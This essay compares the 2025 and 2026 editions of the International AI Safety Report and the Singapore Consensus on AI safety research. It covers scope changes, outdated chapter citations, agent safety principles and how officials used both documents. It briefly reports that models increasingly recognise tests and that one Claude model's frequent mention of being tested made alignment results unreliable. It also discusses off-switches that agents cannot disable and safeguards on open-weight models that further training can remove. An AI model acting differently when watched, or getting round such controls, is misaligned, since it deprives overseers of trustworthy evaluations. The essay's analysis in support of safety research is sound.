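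Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance multiplied by 4.25 for tractability giving 21.25 out of 25. The Consensus covers forecasting only briefly. Several kinds of security work were important but hard to advance with a small grant. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. The Consensus does not distinguish between importance and tractability in this way, though a funder could use the distinction.

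The survey's exact ranking deserves little confidence, however. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and the top-ranked area received three ratings for importance and four for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as a rough guide. They also chose a two-year horizon, which put slower research at a disadvantage. More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranked topics in the narrower field of AI security by importance and cost-effectiveness, using interviews and a workshop with 14 participants.

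The Singapore meeting was easily large enough for a similar exercise, but ranking the topics would have made broad agreement harder. Employees of rival companies can all support research on tampering, incident reports and loss of control without agreeing on which should be funded first. Song and colleagues also tried to include topics suggested by academia, industry and civil society, which tends to make a list longer. Their "priorities" are best understood as topics that a wide range of experts considered worth funding.

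## How the two documents were updated in 2026

### A narrower Report for the Delhi summit

Bengio's group published the second edition of the Report in February 2026, before the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The biggest change was a narrower focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Some of these already cause harm, as when criminals use AI for scams, while others are uncertain but could be severe. The new edition drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the January 2025 edition covered, but keeps the effects on jobs.

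The Report now covers the particular dangers of frontier AI and leaves AI's wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy to other assessments, such as that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Bletchley summit declaration had mentioned both. In his foreword, Bengio argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. He also wanted the Report to complement other work, including the UN panel's. The two projects are separate, although the UN nominates a member of the Report's own advisory panel. Dividing the work this way reduces duplication, but a government that used the 2025 edition for evidence on copyright or bias now has to look elsewhere.

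The cuts made the Report more like the Consensus, which in May 2025 had already left out copyright, environmental impact and methods for protecting privacy. Bengio writes only that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation" and does not mention the Consensus as a reason.

The second edition also looks further ahead. It uses scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and has a section on what AI may be able to do by 2030. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The first Consensus had recommended more work on forecasting, but Bengio again credits other organisations.

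In the last chapter, Section 3.4 on open-weight models and Section 3.5 on societal resilience are particularly relevant to the Consensus. Societal resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse.

### From "builds on" to "complement"

More than 100 people met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 to revise the Consensus, and the new edition followed in July. The 2025 edition says that it "builds on" the Report. The 2026 edition instead says that it "builds on" the 2025 edition, and it describes the Consensus as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report.

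The change from "builds on" to "complement" weakens the claim about where the Consensus's priorities came from. "Builds on" implies that the Report establishes findings and the Consensus then derives research topics from them, whereas "complement" implies only that the Report reviews evidence and the Consensus sets an agenda. The new wording is more accurate, since the first Consensus had already included proposals with little basis in the Report, such as limiting AI's intelligence.

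The Consensus still depends on the Report. It describes itself as a synthesis of research proposals from the Report and other lists of priorities, credits the 2025 Report with inspiring its structure, and follows the Report's definition of general-purpose AI. It does not explain the change of wording, which may have been a minor editorial choice. The Report's statement of scope names the UN panel, not the Consensus, as its example of work the Report aims to complement.

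### A fourth part on societal resilience

The 2026 Consensus keeps its parts on risk assessment, development and control, and adds societal resilience as a fourth. The new part includes research on how to patch vulnerable software faster, identify AI-generated media, trace the actions of AI agents and share reports of serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues also want better measures of how much AI companies use their own models to develop and supervise new ones, because this happens without outside oversight.

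The timing suggests that the Report influenced this addition. The Report's section on resilience came out in February, and the new part of the Consensus cites that section directly under its title. But Bengio and colleagues attribute the addition to growing misuse and malfunctions, which had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. The subject was not entirely new to the Consensus, since the 2025 edition included research on how institutions could adapt to AI.

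The Report may have influenced the Consensus indirectly. Singapore's IMDA, which organised the meeting, cited the 2026 Report in explaining why the Consensus needed updating. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* lists growing misuse and incidents among the reasons, including AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks, but the organisers could have learned about these incidents from many other places. At least ten people also contributed to both documents and could have brought the same idea to each. The sources show that the writers matched the new part to the Report's section on resilience, but not that the section caused them to add it.

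The two documents also moved closer together on open-weight models. The 2026 Consensus acknowledges that these models distribute power and are easier for safety researchers to study, benefits that the first edition left out. It estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability.

Protecting open-weight models from tampering is still difficult. According to the 2026 edition of the Consensus, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps of further training on harmful data. That is still not many, but it is more than the dozens of steps that often defeated safeguards according to the 2025 edition. Filtering the training data looks more promising. In one experiment, it made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning hazardous biology than methods applied after the initial training did. The Consensus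 cites other research for these findings, not the Report's new section on open-weight models.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The July 2026 Consensus comes with a companion report on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little human oversight. Bengio and colleagues added it because companies were deploying agents quickly but were unsure how to do so safely. Its ten principles follow an agent from design to use. In design, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires (a rule known as least privilege), make its identity traceable and record what it does. Before release, they should validate it, test it against attacks and check that groups of agents stay stable. Once it is running, they should watch for departures from its permitted behaviour, keep an off-switch that it cannot disable, make its reasoning understandable and have people review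 its most serious decisions. Each principle addresses a particular hazard. Least privilege, for example, stops an agent that books flights from also reading the company's payroll. The companion report moves from research priorities to practice, since companies can apply some of the principles without waiting for new science. Bengio and colleagues based the principles on developers' documentation, academic research, and standards and rules from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. They took less from the Report, mainly its definition of general-purpose AI and its warning that errors can spread between agents. They call their findings exploratory because methods for managing groups of agents are less settled than, say, methods for restricting a single agent's access.

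### Chapter numbers from the old edition

Each part of the 2026 Consensus names an associated chapter of the Report, but most of the chapter numbers do not match the February 2026 edition.

| Part of the 2026 Consensus | Chapter it cites | Subject in the January 2025 Report | Subject in the February 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 3.3 | Risk identification and assessment | Technical safeguards and monitoring |
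| Development | 3.4.1 | Training more trustworthy models | 3.4 is on open-weight models |
| Control | 3.3.2 | Probably meant as 3.4.2, monitoring and intervention | 3.3 is on technical safeguards and monitoring |
| Societal Resilience | 3.5, labelled "2026" | Not applicable | Building societal resilience |

The section numbers cited for Risk Assessment and Development match the 2025 Report. The number for Control could be a misprint for 3.4.2, which the first Consensus linked to, or an incomplete attempt to update the reference, since section 3.3 of the new Report also covers monitoring. Only the part on resilience clearly cites the current edition.

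The bibliography has a similar problem. Its entry for the Report is dated 2026 but links to the January 2025 edition. This matters most for claims that can quickly become outdated. For example, the new Consensus cites the Report for the claim that current AI is not capable enough to cause a loss of control. The linked edition covers evidence only up to December 2024, about 19 months before the new Consensus came out. The 2026 Report has a section on loss of control, which would have been a better source.

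The Singapore Consensus most likely contains outdated references because some were missed when the old text was updated. Its introduction also places areas of mutual interest, the research that rivals gain from sharing, in the first three parts, even though the new fourth part contains more of them. The outdated references make it difficult to check which findings support which priorities, but they do not show that the 2026 Report was ignored, because the Consensus cites it by name elsewhere.

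### New evidence in a research agenda

The 2026 edition of the Consensus opens each of its four parts with recent developments and the research needed in response, even though its main role is to set an agenda and the Report's is to review evidence. It does this because the Report was already five months old. The Consensus covers research from May and June 2026, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors.

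The February Report stated that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI to assist cyberattacks. The July Consensus adds that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders can use these discoveries to repair software, but attackers can exploit them first. The Consensus therefore recommends research on faster patching and on AI tools that favour defenders.

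Sexual abuse material is another example. The Report found that AI-generated intimate images were a well-documented harm, but that systematic data on how common and severe such harms were remained limited. The Consensus cites an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that photorealistic AI videos depicting child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The Consensus does not give the number of videos in 2024, and such a large percentage may reflect a small starting number. A figure from Unicef, the UN children's agency, gives a better sense of scale, with 1.2 million children in 11 countries saying that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

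The intended division of labour between the two documents worked better on the problem of models recognising tests. The 2026 Report found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The Consensus cites this finding and adds an example from the testing company Apollo Research, which examined a Claude model. The model mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that Apollo concluded the test results were not reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned with its developer's intentions. The Consensus then proposes research on removing the clues that reveal a test and designing tests that are harder to cheat.

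The Consensus cites no source for some of its own forecasts. It predicts that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months, and warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". The Consensus is a more current guide to the evidence, but the Report is safer to rely on because it goes through more outside review.

The Consensus has also moved closer to policy. Policy research remains outside its scope, but a new note sorts its research topics into seven policy areas, including child safety and mental health. In the conclusion, Bengio and colleagues ask policymakers to establish more transparency and reporting from AI developers, and argue that an adversarial race between global powers is in no nation's best interest. They also acknowledge that contributors disagreed about how to rank the priorities. The Report,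 by contrast, still makes no specific policy recommendations.

### How officials have used the two documents

The Report was more prominent in Delhi than it had been in Paris. On 20 February 2026, Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of the UK's AI Security Institute discussed it on a panel. Bengio thought AI's growing autonomy deserved much more attention than it had received, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). A person usually checks a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access.

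Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, argued that governments must turn an understanding of safety into "operable guardrails", often through standards and laws. Her example was a Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful images after being notified. She connected the law to Bengio's comments on misuse, but Singapore had passed it in 2025, so the 2026 Report cannot have prompted it. She also warned that poorly targeted rules could give citizens a false sense of protection.

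Teo also told the panel that the second Singapore meeting would update the research priorities, and she agreed that multi-agent systems would feature prominently. This is one of the clearest links between the two updates, because the minister hosting the Consensus was discussing its next edition with the Report's chair. It is still weak evidence that the Report shaped the new agenda, because agents were already a major concern for companies and Bengio helped lead the work on both documents.

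At another session that day, the moderator, the former US diplomat Eileen Donahoe, named both the Report and the Consensus as foundations for international work on AI safety. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Teo said in answer to a later question that the Consensus's priorities would be out of date "as soon as they are published" and needed updating. She also wanted better tools for testing AI, since companies could not give practical assurances of safety with frameworks and guidelines alone.

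At the Singapore meeting in May, Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus, but did not name the funders or the amounts. She added that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the meeting with the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. She did not mention the Report.

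Singapore made two larger proposals later in the year. In September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan asked the UN General Assembly to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed that interested countries test a shared system for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Neither article links the proposal it covers to the Report or the Consensus. Wong's pilot resembles the Consensus's recommendation on incident reporting, and both draw a comparison with aviation. But Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, had also called in Delhi for more sharing of information about AI failures and near misses, so Wong could have taken the idea from elsewhere.
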